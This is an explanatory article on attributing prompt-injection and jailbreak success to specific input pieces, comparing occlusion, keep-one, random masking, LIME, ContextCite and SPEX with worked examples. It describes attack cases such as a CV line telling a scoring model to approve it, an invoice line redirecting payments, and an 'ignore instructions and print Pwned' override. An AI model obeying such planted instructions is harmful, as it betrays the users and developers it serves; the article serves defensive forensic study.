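# Finding which part of a jailbreak or prompt injection makes it work

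## What it means to locate the working part of an attack

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text in reply. The input is often long and comes from several sources, which can include the application developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any web pages, emails or files that the request calls for. Attackers exploit these systems by writing text that ends up in that input. After an attack succeeds, an investigator has a bad output and perhaps ten thousand words of input, and wants to know which of those words caused the output. Researchers call this task localization, attribution or context traceback.

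### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained an assistant never to print "Pwned", a hacker's traditional boast. The assistant refuses when a user asks for the word directly, but it may print the word when the user asks for a short play about a parrot that squawks it, in which case the request for the play is a jailbreak.

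A prompt injection gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies injections by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of someone who tells a translation tool to ignore its directions and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned". In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read later, often harming the user. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. Most research on localization concerns indirect injection, which is what "prompt injection" usually means on its own.

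Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve it. For example, a planted web page can contain a jailbreak.

A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model, as David C explains, only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. The software therefore doesn't identify which part of its input acted as a command. An investigator can't identify that part by looking for sinister wording either, because whether the model should obey a sentence depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary of the document, the model should summarize this sentence rather than obey it, but if the user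 asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate order.

### Detection and localization

Localization means finding which part of an input is responsible for an attack, while detection means deciding whether the input is hostile at all. Localization begins only once somebody knows that something went wrong. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a problem can be discovered: a user reports a wrong answer, a fact-checking system catches it, a detector flags the input, or developers find it during testing. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction by sorting defenses into prevention, detection and attribution, and it reserves attribution for prompts that a detector has already caught.

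Because localization comes after detection, it runs on few inputs and can be slow. The method in *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card, which would be inconveniently slow for screening every incoming email but is fine for an investigation. However, if an automatic detector is the only trigger for localization, any attack that the detector misses won't be localized either.

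A detector can classify whole inputs accurately and still fail to identify which segments are contaminated. Jia and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a model trained to detect contaminated inputs. In one attack setting, it rarely misclassified whole samples, but it missed 81% of the contaminated segments when given the segments of those samples one at a time.

### The injected text and the payload

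Papers on localization pursue two different targets, sometimes in the same experiment. One is the injected text, meaning everything the attacker put into the input, whether or not it has any effect. The other is the payload, the part on which the attack's success depends. The first is a question of authorship and the second a question of cause. ("Payload" has other uses in the field. For McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, it is one of seven components of an injection, alongside such things as concealment and the delivery vector.)

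Jia and colleagues try to recover everything the attacker inserted, whether or not it helps the attack succeed. This includes the attacker's instruction, any data supplied with it, and the separator, a string placed in front to make the model drop its original task. They score their method by how closely the text it returns matches the inserted text. On one set of tests, with an AI agent working in a simulated Slack workspace, the method recovered only 73% of the injected words, yet removing the text it found cut the attack's success score from 0.92 to 0.05. The researchers conclude that the method had found the critical components and missed peripheral text. That seems right on average, but the averages don't show which words were unnecessary in any particular attack.

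Wang and colleagues aim to find the texts that contribute most to a given output, but their precision and recall measure whether a method finds text the attacker wrote. They split long documents into 100-word passages and count a passage as correct if it contains any of the injected words. In their default test, the attacker's instruction appears five times, and each copy alone can produce the wrong answer. A method that returned only one copy would fully explain the output but score a recall of about one in five. Wang and colleagues also report what happens to the attack after they remove the texts a method finds, which does test cause.

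Conversely, a text can cause an output without being part of an attack. Wang and colleagues cite Google's AI Overviews, which once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. They also describe a context in which a planted instruction tells the model to answer "April 22, 2025" to a question about a television series, while a legitimate sentence elsewhere gives the same date as the true answer. Either text alone is enough to produce that output, so a method that flags both has identified the causes correctly, even though only the instruction came from an attacker.

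In an ordinary jailbreak, the user wrote the whole message, so there is no need to work out which parts came from the attacker. Jia and colleagues remark that localization is unnecessary when the attacker controls all of the data, which is true if the goal is to find the attacker's text. Someone who wants to know why the parrot play worked when the plain request failed still has to find which parts of the message made the difference.

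### Pieces and outcomes

To ask precisely which part of an attack makes it work, an investigator has to define the parts and choose a number that measures how well the attack works.

A piece is the unit that a method removes or scores. It may be a token, a word, a sentence, a passage, a whole document or the result of one tool call. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) starts with coarse units such as sentences and splits only the interesting ones into phrases or words. When the data is already divided, as a page of product reviews is, the natural piece is the one that can be traced to a person, such as a single review.

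The investigator holds fixed everything that isn't treated as a piece of the attack, and the choice of what to hold fixed can change the result. Some injections are conditional. Chang and colleagues give the example of an invoice with a line that takes effect only if the user asks the assistant to pay. An investigator who reruns the case with a request for a summary will see no attack, whichever pieces remain. The model's own reply also complicates the choice, because a model reads the words it has already written when choosing the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, divided credit between those words and the prompt, and found that the words received 29% and the user's question 25%. It is a mistake to treat such a result as a finding about the prompt.

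The outcome function, written *v*(*S*), says how far the attack still succeeds when only the set *S* of pieces is kept. One common choice is the probability that the model would produce the exact original response. For a response of ℓ tokens *y*₁ … *y*_ℓ, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log-probability:

*v*(*S*) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *S*)

Re-scoring the original response gives a smooth number that reflects small changes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The alternative is to have the model write a new response. Researchers can then measure its similarity to the original, look for a given string ("Pwned"), have a second model judge whether it is harmful, or check whether an agent made a forbidden tool call. Nguyen points out that re-scoring tests the exact original text, while generating a new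 response tests what the model would do now.

The parrot example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the user had added "make it rhyme", and the model had written a rhyming play containing the forbidden word. Without the request for rhyme, the model may still print the word, in prose. A judge that checks only for the word would then give the request no importance. But the probability of the original rhyming text would fall sharply, which would make the request look like one of the most important parts of the prompt.

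Tool calls can mislead in a similar way. Chang and colleagues warn that an expected payment call can still send money to the wrong account. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and an injected line changes the account number, the agent calls the payment tool with or without that line. Measuring only whether the tool was called would therefore make no part of the invoice appear responsible. The injected line can be identified only if the measured outcome includes the account number.

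It is less clear how much the choice of outcome function matters in practice. Nguyen treats the score being explained as one of several elements that determine what an attribution means, along with what is held constant and which text can receive credit. Changing such elements one at a time, with the same model, method and prompts, substantially changed which features ranked highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found more agreement in their tests on summaries and question answering. Some measures that used only the output text gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. Neither experiment involved attacks, so a careful investigator will state the outcome function along with the result.

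Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *v*(*S*) is then a success rate over repeated runs, and the investigator must decide how high that rate must be for the attack to count as working. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by making the model always output its most likely next token.

### Four pieces

A small example makes the remaining terms concrete. It extends a two-text attack from Wang and colleagues, in which the output is "Pwned!". An assistant reads a page made up of four pieces:

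- *a* tells the model to ignore its instructions and print Bob's favorite phrase.
- *b* states that Bob's favorite phrase is "Pwned!".
- *c* states the same fact in other words.
- *d* is ordinary text about the date of a meeting.

The attack works if *a* is present with *b* or *c*. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the model prints "Pwned!" and 0 if it does not. The four pieces have sixteen subsets, and the table gives *v*(*S*) for each.

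| Kept from *a*, *b*, *c* | *v*(*S*) without *d* | *v*(*S*) with *d* |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *c* | 1 | 1 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 |

A sufficient subset is a set of pieces that makes the attack work without the rest. Six of the sixteen subsets are sufficient. Two of these, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, are minimal, meaning that the attack fails if any piece is dropped. A blocking set is a set of pieces whose removal makes the attack fail. The minimal blocking sets are {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}. {*b*, *c*} is minimal even though it is larger than {*a*}, because the attack still works if only *b* or only *c* is removed.

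Pieces interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here *v* stays at 0 with either *a* or *b* alone, but rises to 1 with both. This also happens in real attacks. Chang and colleagues describe one on the coding agent Devin that was split across two web pages, each supplying a step the other lacked. Pieces are redundant when either can replace the other, as *b* and *c* can.

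Wang and colleagues define the pure form of each pattern, with names from game theory. In a "unanimity game" the output appears only if every text in a certain set is present, and in an "existence game" any one of the set is enough. They prove that their method finds the responsible texts in those two cases. The four-piece attack mixes the patterns, so the proof does not cover it. The example is still simpler than real attacks in one respect, since adding text never stops it. With a real model an extra sentence can stop an attack, so a set of texts that works alone may fail when other text is present.

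Even so, which pieces count as the working part depends on the task. Someone who wants to stop the attack only has to delete *a*. Someone who wants the shortest input that reproduces it needs *a* and either *b* or *c*. Someone who wants to identify all the injected text needs {*a*, *b*, *c*} if the attacker wrote all three, which is more than either of the other tasks requires. If *b* instead came from an honest fan page about Bob, the injected text is only {*a*, *c*}, but the table doesn't change, because *v* depends on what the model does with the text, not on who wrote it.

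## Removing or keeping one piece at a time

The most direct way to find out what a piece does is to take it out and run the model again. Researchers call this occlusion, or leave-one-out. If *N* is the set of all the pieces, the occlusion score of piece *i* is the amount by which the outcome falls when only that piece is missing:

occlusion(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The opposite test takes out everything else. The keep-one score is the outcome with a single piece present:

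keep-one(*i*) = *v*({*i*})

In practice an investigator works through these steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces and hold the rest of it fixed, including the system prompt and the user's request.
2. Run the full input and record *v*(*N*). If the attack no longer works, recreate the original conditions before going on.
3. For occlusion, remove one piece, run the model on what is left, and subtract the result from *v*(*N*). Put the piece back and repeat with the next one.
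4. For keep-one, run the model with each piece alone. Run it with no pieces as well, because a model that prints "Pwned!" in response to the user's request alone would give every piece a high score.

Each test needs *n* + 1 versions of an input with *n* pieces. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

### Redundant and interacting pieces

In the four-piece example, *a* tells the model to print Bob's favorite phrase, *b* and *c* both state the phrase, and *d* is about a meeting. The scores are:

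| Piece | *v* without the piece | Occlusion score | Keep-one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion finds *a*, but because *b* and *c* are redundant, it gives them the same score as the meeting date. Keep-one finds nothing because the pieces interact. On its own, *a* asks for a phrase that the page doesn't contain, and *b* states the phrase without any request for it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a harmless question. A model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from two texts, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other saying that Bob is taller than Charlie, but not from either text alone.

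Occlusion misses pieces that are redundant, and keep-one misses pieces that work only together. If an attacker pastes two complete copies of an instruction into a page, occlusion gives both copies 0 and keep-one gives both 1. If the attacker splits the instruction so that each half is useless without the other, occlusion gives both halves 1 and keep-one gives both 0. Running both tests handles both of these simple cases but takes about twice the compute. The four-piece attack combines redundancy with interaction, so both tests give *b* and *c* 0 even though neither piece is harmless.

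The next step is to remove several pieces together. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives an algorithm that first masks each piece in turn and records which ones bring the outcome below a chosen threshold. It then tries larger sets of the remaining pieces, smallest first, and skips any set that contains a blocking set it has already found. On the four-piece example it would return the two minimal blocking sets, {*a*} and then {*b*, *c*}. Longer inputs can have too many sets to try. An input with 200 pieces has 19,900 pairs, and Goethals and colleagues stop their search after 60 seconds.

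### What to leave in the gap

Deleting a word can break the sentence around it, and deleting a sentence moves everything that follows. These changes affect the model's output, as does the loss of the piece itself. Deletion is least disruptive when the pieces are whole reviews or search results, since a page with one fewer review is still an ordinary page.

One alternative is to replace the piece with a placeholder. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, replaces a sensitive phrase of *k* tokens with *k* copies of a neutral marker, so that the rest of the text keeps its position. Goethals and colleagues use underscores, but point out that these signal to the model that something is hidden.

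Placeholders can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that scores from such inputs are misleading, because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned to do with a piece. The resulting errors can be biased in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show an image classifier that correctly reports a brain tumor, but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumor visible. They found that this bias grows with the share of the input that is missing. This is a particular problem for keep-one, which blanks out 49 pieces of a 50-piece input.

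Deleting words can also push a model toward one answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave one particular answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% on the intact text. Based on raw accuracy, it seemed to keep only 22% of its above-chance performance. Correcting for the shift toward one answer raised that figure to 49%.

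A similar drift could distort the analysis of an attack in either direction. If damaged text makes a model more likely to refuse, removing any piece will lower the success rate, and pieces that don't matter will look important. If damaged text makes the model more compliant, the drift can cancel the effect of removing a piece that does matter. None of these experiments involved attacks, so they don't show which is more common. An investigator can check for drift by making the same kind of edit to harmless text of similar length and measuring how much the outcome changes.

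Deleting a word and masking it can also give different results. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compares the two methods on the same words, using a system that predicts sentiment from text, sound and video. Agreement was moderate for the strength of the sentiment and weak for the probability of each class, partly because the masking happened after a language model had processed the sentence, so the representations of neighboring words still contained information about the masked one.

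Neutral replacement text keeps the grammar intact, but it can add an effect. Suppose an investigator replaces *b* with "Bob's favorite phrase is 'Hello!'" and leaves *c* in place. The model has two candidate phrases and may print "Hello!". If it does, the attack fails and *b* gets a high score, even though deleting *b* would have changed nothing. A replacement about Bob's favorite color would avoid this. Averaging over several plausible replacements also helps, because the score doesn't depend on any single one.

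Paraphrasing tests whether the wording matters or only the meaning. Goethals and colleagues had a small model write news stories from headlines, and identified 20 words that were often responsible for right-leaning stories. In a set of headlines with many of those words, replacing them with synonyms cut the share of right-leaning stories from 49.8% to 31.4%. The synonyms hardly changed the meaning, so the wording must have mattered. If an attack still works after being paraphrased, a filter that looks for the original words will miss reworded versions.

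Paraphrasing tests also need a control. In a separate test on story prompts, Goethals and colleagues paraphrased the sentences their algorithm picked out, and the average negative-sentiment score of the stories fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

### How large a piece to remove

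Dividing the prompt differently can change the scores. If the investigator treats *b* and *c* as one piece, occlusion gives 1 to *a* and 1 to the combined piece, and no redundancy between pieces remains. Joining *a* and *b* instead gives the combined piece 1 on both tests, and *c* again looks irrelevant.

Testing very small pieces tends to hide effects. A command usually remains understandable without any one of its words, so every word may score near zero even though the sentence is essential. Removing a small piece can also create an effect by breaking the grammar. In tests by Goethals and colleagues, a small model given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking the word "to" reduced this to 1 in 10. The gap left in the middle of the headline seems a likelier cause than any political message in "to".

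If one sentence in a long document contains the attack, removing the whole document shows only that the attack is somewhere inside it. Splitting the text into sentences can also be too coarse. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can start an injection in the middle of a sentence, which leaves clean and hostile text in the same piece. They therefore split the text wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next.

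Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large pieces and split only those that score highly, which saves many runs. With occlusion, this approach still has the redundancy problem. If two documents carry the same instruction, both score zero, so neither is split.

### Telling an effect from chance

So far *v* has been either 0 or 1. Now suppose the full attack succeeds in 60% of runs. The standard error of a success rate *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so with 20 runs it is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 0.11. An investigator who sees 12 successes in 20 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.39 and 0.78.

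An occlusion score is the difference between two such estimates and contains the noise of both. If removing a piece lowers the true rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the standard error of the difference over 20 runs each is about 0.15, which is not much smaller than the effect itself. To detect this drop with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no drop, the investigator needs

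*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

runs of each version. (The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% probability.) For an input with 50 pieces, that makes 51 versions and 4,845 runs. Even then, 50 tests at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms on average if no piece matters. Dividing the permitted risk by 50 corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 205 runs per version, or more than 10,000 in total. Pieces whose removal stops the attack completely are much cheaper to find, since 12 successes in 20 against none in 20 is already clear.

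The usual standard error formula is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that when every run fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 0 to about 0.16 for 0 successes in 20 runs.

By these standards, some published scores are weak evidence. In the headline test, masking "RFK" lowered a second model's count of right-leaning stories from 8 in 10 to 3 in 10. If the word had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The headline also contains nine other words, and masking any of them could have produced a similar difference by chance.

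Setting a model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero makes its responses more repeatable, but not fully. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature zero, 5–12% still did, partly because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. None of the requests included a jailbreak, so the rates for successful attacks could be quite different.

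For outcomes that are harder to count, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole sets of responses. They sample the original and the edited prompt equally often and measure how similar the responses are in meaning, within the original set and between the two sets. They then shuffle the responses between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. The test shows whether an edit changed the responses, but an edit can do that without weakening the attack, as the rhyming parrot play illustrates.

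### Editing jailbreaks component by component

*JailbreakLens* (2024), an early tool that applies these ideas to jailbreaks, uses GPT-4 to sort the sentences of a jailbreak prompt into eight types of component, such as scene setting, character description and required output format. An analyst can then delete a component, rephrase it or replace it with one of another type, and see how the success rate changes.

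In a case study on GPT-3.5, a security researcher ran each combination of template and question three times. For one role-play template, deleting or switching the character description reduced success much more than editing any other component. Some other templates behaved similarly, but the study reports no overall figures for this result.

Errors in the automatic labels make this result less certain. GPT-4 assigned the right type to 80% of 841 test sentences, but it labeled 23% of the scene introductions as character descriptions, so some of the effect attributed to character descriptions may come from scene introductions. GPT-4 also judged whether each attack had worked, choosing among four grades of refusal and compliance. It agreed with the experts on 80% of responses, and on 90% after they added criteria for particular questions. Judging errors make a real difference harder to detect.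 If a judge that only marks success or failure mislabels 20% of successes and 20% of failures, a true drop in success rate from 0.6 to 0.4 is measured as a drop from 0.56 to 0.44, and the number of runs needed per version rises from 95 to about 270.

Few later studies continue this work directly, and most address other questions. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate which prompt features cause jailbreaks to succeed in general. They combined 100 templates with 50 harmful requests, tried the results on seven models for a total of 35,000 attempts, and labeled 37 features of the prompts. Their estimates can suggest hypotheses about a particular jailbreak but don't test them. *NeuroBreak* (2025) examines the model's internals, on the grounds that prompts and responses don't directly explain why a model fails.

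Goethals and colleagues come closest to a systematic version of the deletion test, though they study toxic output from ordinary prompts, not jailbreaks. They ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two small models, then masked words in the prompts that had most often led to toxic text. One prompt, a sentence about the news site Breitbart, produced toxic text in 9 of 100 runs on one model. Masking any one of five words, including "Under" and "high", reduced this to 2 or fewer. Because so many unrelated words appear essential, the outcome is probably fragile and almost any edit disturbs it. If so, the scores are little help in locating a payload.

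## Random masking and fitted linear models

Occlusion removes one piece and leaves the rest of the input alone. Random masking removes about half of the pieces at once, chosen by chance, and does so many times with a fresh choice. Every run then carries some information about every piece, and a regression separates the contributions afterwards. The steps are:

1. Divide the input into *n* pieces and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to keep it. The result is a mask, a row of *n* ones and zeros.
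2. Run the model on the pieces that remain and record the outcome.
3. Repeat with new masks until there are *m* results.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the mask, and read each piece's weight as its score.

The fit chooses the weights *w* that minimize

(1/2*m*) · Σⱼ πⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

Here *y*ⱼ is the outcome of draw *j*, *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that draw kept piece *i* and 0 otherwise, and πⱼ sets how much the draw counts. The intercept *w*₀ is the predicted outcome with no pieces. The first term measures how badly the predictions fit. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as LASSO, on every nonzero weight. Without it, a fit with more pieces than draws has infinitely many equally good solutions. The penalty selects one in which few pieces have nonzero weights.

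Reusing each run for every piece can save a lot of compute. In the earlier example with 50 pieces, detecting a drop in success from 0.6 to 0.4 took 95 runs of each version, or 4,845 in all. With random masks, 190 runs give about 95 with and 95 without any given piece, so the same 190 serve all 50 pieces. This saving assumes that removing a piece still lowers success by as much when half of the other pieces are also missing.

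### LIME and ContextCite

The method comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which called it LIME and used it to explain classifiers. One example was a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that its prediction for one post relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. LIME gives more weight (a larger πⱼ) to masks that stay close to the original input. It uses LASSO only to select a fixed number of pieces, then refits their weights without the penalty.

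LIME explains whichever model receives the masked text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses LIME with 1,500 masks per prompt on a classifier that labels prompts as unsafe. The resulting scores explain the classifier's verdict, so they may not identify the words that make a jailbreak work on the model under attack.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to models that write text. It keeps each sentence with probability 1/2 and counts all draws equally. The linear model is fitted to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the original response, because a straight line fitted to *p* itself could predict values below 0 or above 1. This conversion makes the weights harder to interpret, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A weight of 2 could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.88 or from 0.98 to 0.997.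 The conversion also doesn't work for yes-or-no outcomes, since the formula is infinite at 0 and 1. An investigator who only checks for "Pwned!" can fit the linear model directly to the zeros and ones.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. They explain this with a known result about sparse regression. The number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of pieces that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of pieces. In their data, few sentences mattered to any one statement in a response.

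They also tested whether ContextCite could find injected text, on three sets of attacks:

| Injection | Model | Cases | Ranked first | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Character string found by optimization | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Instruction wrapped in optimized text | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

According to the paper's summary, ContextCite ranks the injection first more than 95% of the time. This matches the results on the third set but not on the other two, which are small. For 20 cases, a 90% success rate has a Wilson interval of 70% to 97%.

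In one of ContextCite's misses, the injected instruction was to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. The answer changed only slightly and still came mostly from the original text, so original sentences scored higher than the injection. In another miss, ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarize an article to the article's own sentence about a protester's death. Phi-3-mini also refused without the injection, so ContextCite had probably found the true cause. The result counted as a miss only because the attacker's text was the target.

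Each of these inputs contained a single injection, which suits a linear model. ContextCite performed worse in tests by Wang and colleagues, where the same instruction appeared several times.

### What the weights leave out

In the four-piece example, the attack works if *a* is present with *b* or *c*, and *d* is irrelevant. If each piece is kept half the time and the model is fitted without a penalty on enough draws, the weights are 3/4 for *a*, 1/4 each for *b* and *c*, and 0 for *d*, with an intercept of −1/4.

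We can work out these weights by hand. With independent half-masks, a piece's weight is its average effect over all subsets of the other pieces, called its Banzhaf value. Adding *a* changes the outcome in three cases out of four, whenever *b* or *c* is present. Adding *b* changes it in one case out of four, when *a* is present and *c* is missing. The attack works in 6 of the 16 subsets, so the average outcome is 3/8. The weights add up to 5/4, and each piece is present half the time, so they contribute 5/8 on average. The intercept is therefore 3/8 − 5/8 = −1/4.

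This is already better than occlusion, which gave *b* and *c* the same score as the meeting date. But the predictions are often wrong:

| Kept from *a*, *b*, *c* | Actual outcome | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | −1/4 |
| *a* | 0 | 1/2 |
| *b* or *c* alone | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, *c* | 0 | 1/4 |
| *a* with *b* or *c* | 1 | 3/4 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 |

Deleting *b* alone from the full page does not affect the attack, and deleting both *b* and *c* stops it. The linear model wrongly predicts that the attack's success falls by a quarter in the first case and by half in the second.

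The penalty can make the results worse. With many draws, it moves every weight toward zero by 4λ. At λ = 0.01, the weights become 0.71, 0.21, 0.21 and 0. At λ = 1/16, the weights of *b* and *c* drop to zero and only *a* remains, as in occlusion.

The problem is worse with the two simple attacks used earlier to compare occlusion and keep-one: two complete copies of an instruction, and an instruction split into two halves. In both attacks, each piece gets a weight of 1/2. Only the intercept differs, at 1/4 for the copies and −1/4 for the halves. ContextCite's algorithm returns the weights without the intercept, so its output is the same for both attacks, whereas occlusion distinguishes them.

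Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognize that repeated information can make the linear model fail. They suggest setting some masks aside and checking how well the fitted model ranks their outcomes. The check is worth doing, but it would miss the model's failure on the four-piece attack. There, the model predicts at least 3/4 for every subset that works and at most 1/2 for every subset that fails, so it ranks every working subset above every failing one. The size of the errors is more informative, since the model accounts for 11/15 (73%) of the variation in outcomes.

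### Adding interaction terms

One remedy is to give combinations of pieces their own weights. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write such a model as

*v̂*(*S*) = Σ_T β_T · [*T* ⊆ *S*]

where the bracket is 1 if *S* contains every piece of the combination *T*, and 0 otherwise. This form fits the four-piece attack exactly. The pairs {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} each get a weight of 1, the triple {*a*, *b*, *c*} gets −1 so that the success isn't counted twice, and everything else gets 0. It also tells copies from halves. Two halves have a single weight of +1 on the pair. Two copies have a weight of 1 each and −1 on the pair.

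Fitting a weight for every combination of pieces is difficult because there are so many. Fifty pieces have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each involves only a few pieces. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. Each important combination then leaves a recognizable pattern in the outcomes, which a decoder can use to identify the combination. SPEX handles inputs of about 1,000 pieces, and on long inputs it predicted the effect of new masks up to 20% better than methods that score pieces individually.

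It still needs many runs, about 20,000 for an input of 100 pieces. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this roughly tenfold. They fit a series of small decision trees to random masks, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and then read the important combinations off the trees. Their model kept improving with more runs after the plain LASSO model had stopped. The method relies on a pattern they observed in language models: when a combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. In simulations without that pattern, the trees did poorly. Thies and colleagues also use trees and report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

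The experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX used film reviews, reading questions and images, not attacks. The closest example to an attack is a modified trolley problem that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. Scoring words individually attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing them to "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX identified a combination of four words, the two uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. As with any paraphrasing test, replacing four other words would be a useful control.

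### When random masks carry no signal

Interaction terms can't help if the outcome rarely changes. Suppose an attack works only if ten particular pieces are all present. A random half-mask keeps all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With 32 draws, there is a 97% chance that every one fails, and in that case a regression gives every piece a weight of zero. Even SPEX's 20,000 runs would contain only about 20 successes.

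Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If a page has five copies of an instruction and any one is enough, at least one survives in 31 of 32 draws on average. A set of 32 draws then has a 36% chance of containing no failures, in which case every weight is again zero.

The obvious adjustment is to change the share of pieces kept, but whatever helps one of these attacks hurts the other:

| Share kept | All ten needed pieces survive | All five copies disappear |
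|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 32 |
| 80% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 100,000 |

The investigator doesn't know in advance which kind of attack it is, but can usually tell from a few trial draws at several shares. The best share is roughly the one at which the attack succeeds half the time. Such a share always exists if the attack works on the full input and fails on the empty one, because the success rate changes smoothly as the share kept falls from 1 to 0.

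LIME's sampling is a compromise. It picks how many pieces to keep, with every number equally likely, then picks which ones. It keeps all ten needed pieces in about 1 draw in 11 and removes all five copies in about 1 in 6. But the draws that remove all five copies tend to remove most of the text, and LIME gives these the least weight because they are far from the original.

A graded outcome, such as the probability of "Pwned!", also helps. That probability may rise a little when seven of the ten pieces are present, even though the model doesn't print "Pwned!". A regression can use that rise, whereas a yes-or-no outcome would record those draws only as failures.

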